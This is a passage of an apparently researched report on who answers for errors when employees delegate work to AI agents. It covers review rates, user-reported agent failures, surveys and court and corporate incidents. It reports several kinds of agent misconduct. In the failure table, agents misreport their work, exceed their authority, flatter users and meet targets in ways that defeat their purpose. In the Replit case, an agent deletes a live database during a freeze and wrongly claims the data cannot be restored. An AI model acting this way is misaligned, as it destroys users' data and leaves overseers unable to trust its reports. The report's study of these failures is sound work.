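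These measures cannot show whether the lighter review did any harm. They would miss an undiscovered security hole, or code that works but will be hard to change later. They also cannot show whether the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or whether the agents made fewer errors to begin with. Managers at the company increased their output most, by about 86%, probably because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. Some of the new work may therefore have come from people with less recent practice at judging it.

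The change was less dramatic at other companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Among those the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. An employer who looked only at the average could miss the few people whose work mostly goes unreviewed.

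The number of comments on a pull request is also an unreliable sign of human attention. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments than those from humans, and interpreted this as reviewers engaging more actively. At He and colleagues' company, however, automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments, so a long discussion can be largely between machines.

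### What goes wrong while the agent works

Users who watch an agent run into problems with how it works as well as problems in the finished code, which is all that reviewers see. Mittal and colleagues collected posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which the agent had done the work in a way the user did not expect, and excluded general complaints and cases in which it was unable to do the task. They drew up a list of failure types from posts they had read, used a language model to suggest types they had missed, and then had the model classify all the posts. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. When they compared its labels with human ones, nearly all the failures it reported were real, but it had missed about a third of those that people had identified.

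The table shows the seven classes of failure, with invented examples from the invoice case.

| Class of failure | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting time or money, or stopping too early | 29.0% | The agent rereads one invoice for an hour |
| Ignoring instructions or the agreed plan | 26.8% | It leaves out the duplicate check in the plan the analyst approved |
| Giving a false account of its work | 17.3% | It reports that it compared every delivery record, but it skipped some |
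| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | It releases a payment without asking |
| Misleading or flattering the user | 6.8% | It agrees that two invoices are separate, despite the evidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | It sends one supplier's prices to another |
| Meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose | 1.9% | It clears the list of unmatched invoices by marking them as resolved |

Two of these classes undermine common ways of checking. Users often approve a plan and then read a summary at the end, but the agent may depart from the plan and report that it followed it. In one case from Reddit, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files, but the user later found that one had not changed. One participant in the follow-up survey of 73 users had learned to check the actual changes instead of trusting the agent's summary, as the invoice analyst could do by opening the ledger.

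The percentages show what people chose to post about, mostly in communities for programmers, not how common each failure is. When Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants which failures they had experienced, the answers were unrelated to the frequencies on Reddit. For example, 15 of the 17 people asked about it had seen an agent defer to them against the evidence, but only five of 17 had seen one get around a security control. Users can see deference on the screen but may never find out that an agent bypassed a control.

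Participants were also poor at recalling failures without prompting. Asked at the start for an occasion when an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of this kind, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. When participants later read short scenarios, at least one person recognised each type from experience. An employer who asks staff "Has anything gone wrong lately?" will therefore get a very incomplete list. Showing staff five or six short cases and asking whether they have seen anything similar would probably produce a better list and provide training material.

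People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again, perhaps because they had learned how to deal with it. The most common longer-term remedy participants proposed was giving the agent better instructions, at 36%. This makes sense when an agent has misunderstood, but does little when it ignores instructions. When the agent gave a false account of its work, participants more often proposed checking by hand.

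Some problems develop too slowly for anyone to post about them. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when agents take on 2,078 office tasks. In 17% of the scenarios, workers gradually stopped questioning or checking the agent. In about 70% of the scenarios where an agent made an error, a person was working alongside it. These percentages describe what the model wrote and are not rates of actual harm. But 45 workers rated the plausibility of a sample from their own occupations, giving an average of 4.0 out of 5. Because most of the observed cases come from programmers, the scenarios could help employers outside software decide what to look for.

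### Answering for decisions that a system has made

Logs and online posts show little of what happens to workers who disagree with the system. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management at their workplaces in the United States. Each had used an AI system at work for at least three months and demonstrated it during the interview. The systems included diagnostic aids, automated loan underwriting and staff scheduling. These differ from the language-model agents discussed elsewhere in this report, but their users faced the same question of who makes a decision and who is accountable for it.

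The six doctors still made the final decision. They wanted to know when the system was likely to be wrong, for example because a scan was of poor quality. The systems gave everyone the same output, although experienced doctors preferred a brief signal to compare with their own judgement and trainees needed a longer explanation to learn from.

The five finance workers had less authority. The underwriting system approved or refused loans, and they had to explain its decisions to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer said he could not explain to two friends in very similar situations why the system had approved one and refused the other. Two branch managers mentioned customers who had gone bankrupt after medical problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had missed something important, but they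 had little opportunity to add the information or change the result.

Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry: workers remain accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to an AI system. In Bovens's terms, the banker is the actor and the customer is a kind of forum, but the banker cannot give the explanation that accountability requires. The banker needs the reasons for the refusal, some idea of what the customer could change, and a way to send an unusual case to someone who can overrule the system. More training in how to use the system would not help much.

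In the management cases, workers could formally disagree, but they faced pressure not to. A recruiting director said that the AI's recommendation became the starting point and that anyone who chose differently had to justify that choice to the team. At a restaurant chain, someone came in once a week to check whether the crew was following the scheduling system. The staff would comply for a while and then go back to arranging the work as they preferred. A supply chain analyst complained that ignoring the system's output disrupted everyone else's work.

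These accounts suggest another reason for high approval rates, besides safe requests and inattention. A user may read a recommendation, doubt it and accept it anyway, because accepting takes one click while refusing requires a written explanation. Planted errors might not reveal this if the user knows she is being tested and feels free to object. The employer would learn more by asking her in confidence how often she has approved something she doubted. Singapore suggests that reviewers justify in writing both approvals and rejections of high-risk actions, which would also make the two choices take equal effort.

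The interviews covered only 16 people and three kinds of system, so they cannot show how common any of this is. They do show that people with the same job title can have different degrees of authority. Lee and colleagues advise organisations to decide, before introducing a system, where it will fit in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its output and what support that person will need. The invoice analyst's written duties might let her refuse any payment, but she has much less authority in practice if her manager asks her to explain every payment she holds back and never asks about those she approves.

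## What surveys say about blame, checking and training

Business leaders disagree about who is responsible when AI makes a serious mistake, according to a survey by the Wharton business school's AI research centre and the market research firm GBK Collective. About a quarter name the employee who used the AI, about a quarter that employee's manager, and about a quarter the company's risk team. About 10% blame the provider, and about as many are unsure. Entrepreneur reported the survey in *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*.

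Other surveys have asked workers about their training, how they check AI output, and whether they use AI against company rules. Workers can report some of this reliably, such as whether they know whom to call when an agent goes wrong, but they are much less reliable on how well they check.

### Who should answer for a mistake

Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), published on 13 October, is based on a survey of 1,416 leaders and employees at US companies. However, *Entrepreneur* describes the respondents as more than 1,000 business leaders, from managers to founders. If only leaders answered the question about blame, its results exclude most people in the invoice analyst's position.

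Press accounts also differ on what respondents were asked. Entrepreneur refers to the employee "using the agent". Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper article based partly on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a question about a chatbot that makes a significant error. The difference matters because it is more natural to blame users for relying on a chatbot's wrong answer than for something an agent did before they saw it.

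The reported shares add up to about 95%, so each leader probably had to pick one answer. If so, they couldn't say that several people share the responsibility, which is often the most sensible answer. Leaders may also have understood responsibility differently. Someone thinking about who should have prevented the error might name the risk team, while someone thinking about who made it might name the employee.

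Even so, the disagreement could cause trouble inside a company. Two leaders answering independently in these proportions would name the same party only about 20% of the time (3 × 0.25² + 0.1²). Leaders at the same company may agree more often because they work under the same policies. But if they have never discussed the matter, how the analyst is treated after the double payment could depend on which of them hears about it first.

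Jeremy Korst, one of the study's leaders, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior executives who is responsible, they most often reply that they have never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh. Yet only about a tenth of the survey's respondents said they were unsure. People often choose an answer when a questionnaire lists options, so some of the others may have formed their opinion on the spot.

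Most of the managers keep a person involved before an agent's work takes effect. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that 48% let AI do the work but require someone's approval, 35% use it for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act autonomously with monitoring or spot checks. In the largest group, an identifiable person approves the work, but judging by the logs from Claude Code, that person may approve nearly everything.

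The Conference Board, a business research organisation, surveyed 775 leaders, and 37% said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear, according to IT-Online's *AI is changing leadership faster than organisations are adapting* (2026). Clear ownership or formal governance was much more common where AI was highly integrated into work (85%) than where organisations were still exploring it (26%). Companies may clarify ownership as they gain experience, or those with clear rules may find it easier to adopt AI. Owning a decision about AI is different from answering for what an agent produces, and the Conference Board recommends that employers define both.

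Senior executives sometimes complain of the same mismatch between accountability and control as the bankers who had to explain loan refusals. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control (ESG Dive, 2026). They have some power to change that, by refusing to approve a system or asking for a larger budget, but an analyst with the same complaint would have fewer options.

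Workers worry about accountability too. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, surveyed 2,132 knowledge workers in Australia and New Zealand with the polling firm YouGov. In Salesforce's *Three Quarters of ANZ Knowledge Workers Embrace AI Agents*, 38% named a lack of accountability for AI mistakes as their top concern, the most common answer. The figure does not separate workers who fear that nobody will be held responsible for a mistake from those who fear being held responsible themselves.

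### Whom to call

In August 2025, the workplace software company Asana surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and Britain. A third didn't know whom to contact about an AI-related problem, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*. A human contact is one of the five things Singapore's framework suggests telling users about. An employer may well have appointed someone, but an analyst who doesn't know who it is can't report a mismatched invoice to them.

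ITPro says an earlier Wharton survey supports this result because it found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. The figures are similar but measure different things. A finance department may not know that its company has a chief AI officer, and a company without one may still have a good help desk.

Asana sells software for organising work, so it benefits from evidence that workplaces are badly organised. The answers may still be accurate, but this interest may have influenced which questions the company asked and which results it publicised. HR Dive reports that 62% of the workers surveyed considered agents unreliable, and 54% said agents would create extra work because teams would have to correct or redo the output.

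Asana's survey figures on delegation have changed meaning as people repeated them. HR Dive says workers *would* delegate 27% of their work to agents today, while *Workers want to hand over a third of their jobs to AI* says they *currently* delegate about 27%. *Workers Expect AI to Take On a Third Of Their Workload*, by Greenberg, presents the British figure of 25% as the share of workers who are ready to delegate. An employer estimating how much agent output its staff have to check would need to know which of these Asana asked, because willingness to delegate doesn't create any work to review.

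### Training that leaders think is adequate

Leaders think more highly of AI training than the employees who receive it do. In Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), 78% of leaders said that employees get adequate training, but only 56% of entry- and mid-level employees agreed. The leaders and employees surveyed may not work at the same companies, so some of the gap may come from differences between companies. Still, before blaming an analyst for checking an AI agent's work badly, a manager should ask the analyst, and not only the training department, whether the training was useful.

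Neither percentage measures course attendance, which an employer can find in its own records. The word "adequate" also leaves the purpose of the training unclear. An employee may feel well prepared to write instructions for an agent but have had no practice at finding its errors.

In the Conference Board's survey, 72% of leaders favoured hands-on practice with AI tools over more traditional training methods. This preference fits the experiments on automated aids, provided people practise on the tool's failures as well as its features. Four in ten also ranked knowing when human judgement should override AI among the most important new skills for leaders.

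Many workers have no clear rules for using AI. *Workers Are Adopting AI Faster Than Their Employers Are Guiding Them* (2026), by the leadership consultancy Idealis Advisory, reports a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 US workers. In the survey, 62% used generative AI at work, up from 46% a year earlier, but only 40% said their company had clear guidelines for it. An employee without guidelines has to guess how much to check, and it is harder to call her careless if she guesses wrong.

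### Two opposite answers about checking

The largest of these surveys, by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. *Trust, Use and Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) states that the university's researchers led the design, data collection and analysis. This gives some protection against KPMG's interest in selling advice about AI.

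TechInformed reports that 66% of surveyed employees rely on AI output without checking its accuracy. AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* reports that 79% of AI users always or often verify it. AlphaSense sells AI research tools to businesses and promotes output that a professional can "check once, stand behind".

Both figures could be accurate, because a worker who checks four AI answers in five often verifies AI's output and sometimes relies on it unchecked. The surveys also covered different groups, as AlphaSense surveyed people in business and finance, where checking figures is part of the job, at least a year after the other survey. If both percentages described the same group, at least 45% of its members would have to fit both descriptions. Neither percentage measures the share of outputs that people checked.

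The 66% may refer only to employees who use AI. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* says that the survey covered more than 32,000 workers and that 58% of employees intentionally use AI at work. If the 66% refers to those users, it is only about 38% of all employees, and the statement in Desmarais (2025) that "most employees" use AI and don't fact-check it would be an exaggeration.

The answers in the Melbourne and KPMG survey mostly concern chatbots and similar tools, because the survey ended in January 2025, when few office workers had agents. The question "Do you check the output before you use it?" is clear for a chatbot, but for an agent that writes to the ledger, checking could mean reading the plan, approving each entry or looking at the ledger afterwards, when the payment may already have gone out. An employer would learn more by asking an analyst what she compared in her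 last batch and whether the agent could have paid anyone before she made the comparison.

PA Consulting found that 26% of respondents felt uncomfortable signing off work shaped by AI, according to ITPro's *Enterprises are facing a “capability paradox” with AI skills*. Whether this discomfort is a problem depends on its cause. An analyst who knows she had no time to compare the invoices should be uncomfortable, and training that only made her more confident would do harm.

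### Hidden use and forbidden use

Nearly half of employees in the Melbourne and KPMG survey admitted using AI in ways that breach company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to public tools, TechInformed reports. In AlphaSense's survey, 51% used AI tools that their IT department had not approved. Senior executives were the most likely to use two or more such tools, at 36%, so this is not mainly a problem among junior staff.

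Secrecy and rule-breaking don't always go together. A manager may tolerate an unapproved tool, and an employee may hide her use of an approved one because she expects colleagues to think less of her work. Nicole Gillespie, who led the Melbourne study, attributes some of the secrecy to bans. "If employers prohibit Gen AI, people hide what they're doing," she told HR Grapevine (2025). She also said that people feel pressure to use the tools just to keep up. A ban may therefore make use less visible without reducing it, and an employer can't teach people to check an agent it doesn't know they use.

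People who hide their AI use from an employer may also hide it in a questionnaire, especially if the employer sends it. To protect them, a survey can ask whether they hide their use and have each employee privately toss a coin before answering. Employees answer "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. If 70% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from employees who tossed heads. The other 20 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of employees hide their use. The employer learns the rate but can't tell from a "yes" whether a particular employee hides their use. The method needs a large group, and employees have to believe that nobody else sees their toss.

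### The figures side by side

The wording below follows the published reports and press accounts, which often paraphrase the question.

| Source | Date and sample | Answer as reported | Chatbots or agents? | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur, on the Wharton survey | October 2026 (published); over 1,000 business leaders | About 25% each hold the employee, the manager or the risk team responsible; about 10% the provider | Accounts differ | Wharton and GBK Collective, a market research firm |
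| ITPro, on Asana's survey | August 2025; 2,025 US and UK knowledge workers | A third have no idea whom to contact about an AI-related issue | AI in general | Asana, which sells workplace software |
| Wharton and GBK Collective | October 2026 (published); 1,416 US leaders and employees | 78% of leaders and 56% of employees say AI training is adequate | AI in general | The same two bodies |
| Idealis Advisory | 2026; over 15,000 US workers | 40% say their company has clear guidelines | Generative AI | Idealis, which sells leadership advice |
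| TechInformed, on the Melbourne and KPMG survey | November 2024 to January 2025; over 32,000 workers | 66% rely on output without checking its accuracy; nearly half breach company policy | AI in general, mostly before agents | University of Melbourne and KPMG |
| AlphaSense | 2026; people in business and finance | 79% of AI users verify output always or often; 51% use unapproved tools | AI in general | AlphaSense, which sells AI research tools |

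### Why a good answer may not mean a good check

People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the 66% who admit relying on unchecked output is probably too low and the 79% who say they verify it is probably too high. Even honest answers about checking don't show how many errors people find. In the study by Wiles and colleagues, managers found about 41% of the planted errors. An analyst who checked 80% of her agent's outputs and did as well as those managers could truthfully say that she often verifies its work, but she would catch only about a third of all errors (0.8 × 0.41 = 33%).

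AlphaSense also says bad AI output has "burned" 62% of its respondents at least once. The other 38% may have been luckier, checked more carefully, or passed on mistakes that nobody has found yet.

Differences between trained and untrained workers may also reflect how well their companies are managed. Idealis found that 80% of employees at companies with clear AI guidelines had access to skill development, compared with 56% elsewhere. Engagement at work was also higher, at 66% compared with 54%. Idealis credits the guidelines for this. But a well-managed company is likely to have clear guidelines, good training and contented staff, and might have had the last two without the guidelines.

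The same thing can happen among colleagues. In an invented example, a company has 500 careful employees and 500 hasty ones, and offers a voluntary course that has no effect. Of the careful employees, 80% regularly check their agents' work and 70% sign up for the course. For the hasty ones, both figures are 30%.

| | Careful employees | Hasty employees | Employees who check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 350, of whom 280 check | 150, of whom 45 check | 325 of 500 (65%) |
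| Did not take it | 150, of whom 120 check | 350, of whom 105 check | 225 of 500 (45%) |

Comparing trained employees with the rest can mislead in either direction. Trained employees may check far more often even if the course taught them nothing. If managers send people on the course after they have made mistakes, trained employees may look worse than the rest even when the course works.

A course can also change how people answer a survey without changing how they work. Someone who has just heard a trainer repeat "always verify" knows which answers are expected on the feedback form. The employer can avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing which half of the volunteers takes the course first, then comparing how many planted errors each half finds before the other half takes it.

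## What happened after delegated work failed

When AI-assisted work has failed in public, the organisation that used the AI has usually borne at least part of the consequences. Individual users have faced fines or discipline mainly where professional duties made them responsible for the work. Of the seven cases below, only Replit's and Amazon's clearly involved agents. In most of the others, software generated text and a person passed it on, but these cases still help show who could have caught the error and who bore the consequences.

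### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief opposing an airline's motion to dismiss his client's injury claim in a New York federal court. A colleague signed the brief, which cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's public database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the firm had trouble finding federal precedents because its research subscription was limited. The same limit would have made the invented cases harder to check.

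The lawyers had a clear warning after they filed the brief, when the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases ChatGPT had supplied. Instead of looking up each decision, they submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found "acts of conscious avoidance", fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Charlotin records no change in how the firm checks its filings.

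Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor, an increase of about five a day. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of court cases with AI errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true because the database keeps growing even when new cases become rarer, and it also gains older cases as people find them. The total is therefore a poor measure of whether lawyers are becoming more careful.

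Judges now expect lawyers to know the risk of errors in AI-assisted briefs. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a ruling in which a judge wrote that ignorance of the risk "is no longer an excuse", fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Getting caught does not always make people check their work. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers for an American campaign group who cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more of them.

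Some users may not realise that they have relied on AI. An English crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court in 2026, and the Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer in an internet search. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Guardian's report, says two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". A rule that covers only deliberate use of a chatbot would not cover such a search.

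In another English case, the AI apparently produced what the user asked for. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot an interview transcript and asked for a victim's statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The instruction itself was improper, so checking the output for errors would not have helped. The police force removed the officer from frontline duty, according to the Guardian's report as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

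### A judge who answered for a clerk's draft

A federal judge in Mississippi was taken off a case in October 2026 after a law clerk used generative AI on a court order. The case challenged the constitutionality of a state law restricting teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion in public schools, and the order temporarily blocked that law. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the order cited an appeal decision that did not exist, misidentified the parties, quoted invented passages of the legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people.

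It is unclear what the clerk knew about the tool. Apparently no one compared the draft with the case file, since anyone who did would have noticed parties and witnesses who did not belong in the draft. The district court acknowledged that the draft should never have become part of the record.

The two courts disagreed about how serious the errors were. The district court called them "clerical" and said they did not affect its main legal reasoning. The Fifth Circuit, the appeal court, concluded that the district court, or its "AI agent", had "ignored and manipulated governing law". The clerk had used a generative tool, and nothing in Dechert's account suggests that the tool acted on its own. The appeal court found that an observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings. It set aside a preliminary injunction and sent the case to another judge.

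The judge therefore answered publicly for a draft the clerk had produced. Making the person at the top answer for everyone is one of Bovens's ways of dealing with the problem of many hands. It is easier to justify here than in many companies, because a judge has the authority to reject a draft and decide how carefully staff must check it. But the people who had challenged the law also lost their injunction, and they had no control over how the court wrote its orders.

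### Deloitte's refund in Australia

Deloitte Australia repaid part of its fee for a government report after an academic found that it cited works that did not exist. The report examined the computer system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte (2025) told Australia's Department of Finance that, near the end of the project, its staff had used generative AI for two publishing tasks: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. Completing a citation can involve adding information, which made it possible for the model to fabricate details.

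Deloitte said everyone on the team had received training on the limits of generative AI and the importance of checking all output against the original sources, which was the check this work needed. Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, the academic who found the errors, told the press he had recognised the titles as fake because he knew his colleagues' work. A reviewer without that knowledge could have checked the titles by looking the books up.

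One error would have been harder to find because the report cited a real journal article, but under a false title. According to the journalist who contacted the government, the report also used the article to support a point that the article did not make. A reviewer who searched for the author, journal and year would have found an article and might not have checked further.

Deloitte gave two different accounts of its checking. On 2 September 2025, it said staff had reviewed the output in accordance with their training and had corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology from its chief executive, Deloitte accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The difference matters to the staff involved because in the first account they did the required check imperfectly, while in the second somebody failed to follow the process.

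The firm and its client also disagreed about disclosure. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client, the employment department, of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte had never told her department that AI was the cause. In her letter, released in *Urgent response requested* (2025), she added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. The client had approved AI for analysing computer code after a proposal set out the risks. The known errors came from the publishing tasks, which probably looked too minor to need the same scrutiny.

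Rishniw demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract, and it did. An unnamed source in the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) said the partner responsible was "retiring". The head of the employment department told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output, but she did not know how many.

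Deloitte's chief risk officer directed an independent review, and the firm issued a corrected report, which it said had the same findings and recommendations. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes. The new methodology section disclosed the use of AI to analyse the code, but the letter describing the changes mentions no disclosure of its use on the citations. The report needed further corrections in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*.

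An accounting professor quoted by CFO Dive advised firms to review AI output as if an intern had prepared it. That sets a reasonable level of effort, but it could lead reviewers to look for the wrong errors. A model that cannot find a page number may make up a plausible one, while an intern will probably leave a gap or ask.

A second Deloitte report, this one in Canada, had similar problems. After a news outlet found fake citations in the C$1.6 million report on health staffing, the provincial government that had paid for it revised its tender templates and submission forms in January 2026, Canadian Accountant reports.

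### The Replit agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out an AI agent from the software company Replit by having it build an application from plain-language instructions. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live database, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

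Lemkin knew by then that the agent was unreliable. He had already complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", according to Tom's Hardware, but at the end of the eighth day he was still fairly positive about it. He was aware of a real risk and carried on, which meets the moderate standard for blame. But it is less clear that he knew the agent could still change the live data during a freeze.

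The missing safeguard was a technical barrier between the agent and the live database. The freeze evidently did not block the agent's access, so it worked only as long as the agent followed it. Lemkin said that the agent had ignored his orders, while Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible", as quoted by NDTV. In Masad's account, the problem was the system's design, which a more obedient agent would have only partly solved.

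The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back, Vanlightly reports. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback also reversed database changes. A user who believed the agent and did not check the documentation might have given up on recoverable data.

Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Lemkin lost time and some confidence in the product, but apparently no data in the end. He was testing the agent as a company founder. An employee in his place might have had to explain the deletion to a superior before anyone knew the data could be restored.

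### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which helps Amazon's cloud customers track their spending, failed after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to it. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter, says that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

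Amazon disputes the cause of the interruption. It attributes the problem to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It describes the interruption as brief and limited to one service in one of its 39 regions, and says no customers contacted the company about it.

Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that the agent received the same permissions as the person running it, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. These accounts are compatible, since the agent may have chosen a destructive action that the access controls should have stopped.

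Amazon's explanation does not establish which user made the error. The engineer who started Kiro may have been careless, but someone else may have set up the permissions, and the engineer may not have known how broad they were. If so, "user error" describes a mistake by the organisation and could still leave the engineer in a moral crumple zone. Following Singapore's advice that an agent should not have more authority than its user would not have prevented the incident, because the user also had too much authority.

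Gizmodo objects that although a person could have made the same mistake, an AI agent made this one. That is true, but one incident cannot show whether agents make such mistakes more often than people do. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that they do. To settle the question, Amazon would have to compare destructive changes per thousand actions by agents and by engineers doing similar work, and neither account gives those figures.

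Employees also told the newspaper that another Amazon AI tool had been at the centre of a second, earlier disruption. Amazon first said that user error was to blame "in both instances" and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing service. In a later post, it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon does not explain the difference between these statements, but something may have failed inside the company without disrupting the cloud service.

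Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and, according to the Financial Times, trained its staff. Neither account mentions anyone being disciplined. Employees also said the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked whether they did, so using an agent may not have been entirely voluntary.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

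Air Canada tried and failed to avoid responsibility for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the website said they could not apply after travelling.

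In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot had linked to the page with the right policy. Rivers (2024) found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to know which part was correct. The airline therefore should have checked the chatbot's answers against its policy.

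Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Taken literally, the argument would also have freed the airline from responsibility for what its human staff told customers.

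The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. Before the ruling, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and does not bind other courts. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The airline also relied on its contract terms but failed to supply them, so the case did not test whether a clearly worded disclaimer would have worked. The case did not involve an employee, and the tribunal did not consider whether an airline could discipline the person who maintained the chatbot or whether an employee who used one at work would have a duty to check its answers.

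### Emails to 18,000 customers

The least reliable case concerns an employee at a large US retailer who used AI to automate customer emails. A mistake in the instructions caused the AI to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours, according to Entrepreneur. The story comes from a vice president at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software and therefore benefits from such stories. She did not name the retailer, and the published account omits what the employee knew, whether the AI was an agent and whether anyone lost their job.

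If the figures are right, the system sent more than 50 emails a minute, far too many for one person to read. An employer could have held the first 100 for approval and capped the number sent per hour. The retailer received thousands of service requests, but how it responded is unknown.

The same vice president described a marketing employee who made a mistake in a prompt, which caused an electronics company's product to be listed at an 85% discount for three hours. More than 700 customers placed orders. Here too, a simple limit on price changes could have stopped the error, which the employee had not noticed.

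### Who bore the cost

| Case | What the AI did | Missing check or safeguard | Who bore the cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Generated text | Looking up the cited decisions | Two lawyers and their firm, $5,000 | No change recorded at the firm |
| Mississippi court order | Generated text | Comparing the draft with the case file | The judge, who lost the case, and the challengers, who lost their injunction | Another judge took over |
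| Deloitte Australia | Generated text | Comparing citations with the sources | The firm, A$97,587.11; reportedly also a partner and staff | Corrected reports and a review led by the chief risk officer |
| Replit | Agent | A barrier between the agent and live data | Lemkin, in lost time, and Replit, which promised a refund | Separate databases for development and production |
| Amazon | Agent | Narrower permissions and a second approval | Amazon, and any customers who needed the service | Mandatory peer review and staff training |
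| Air Canada | Chatbot that answered a customer | Making the answers match the policy | The airline, C$812.02 | The company said it had noted the problem |
| Unnamed retailer (anecdote) | Sent emails; possibly an agent | A trial batch or sending limit (inferred) | The retailer and its customers | Unknown |

The organisation that used the AI bore at least some of the cost in five of the seven cases, counting the law firm in *Mata* and the retailer. An outside provider offered compensation only in the Replit case. Amazon had supplied its own agent, so it could not pass the loss to another company.

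Known penalties for individual users were less common. The lawyers in *Mata* had to pay a fine, and Deloitte reportedly disciplined some of its staff. Both cases involved professionals who had to vouch for a document's accuracy. In the two agent cases, the companies changed what the agent could access or who had to approve a change, and there is no sign that they punished the user. Two cases are too few to show that employers treat agent errors more leniently.

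Fines and refunds also don't reflect the harm to people who never used the AI. A New York judge quoted by AFP pointed out that invented citations waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money. Deloitte's report credited academics with books they had never written. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file invented citations still win their clients' cases on the merits, although the lawyers' credibility is "in tatters".

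### Which failures become public

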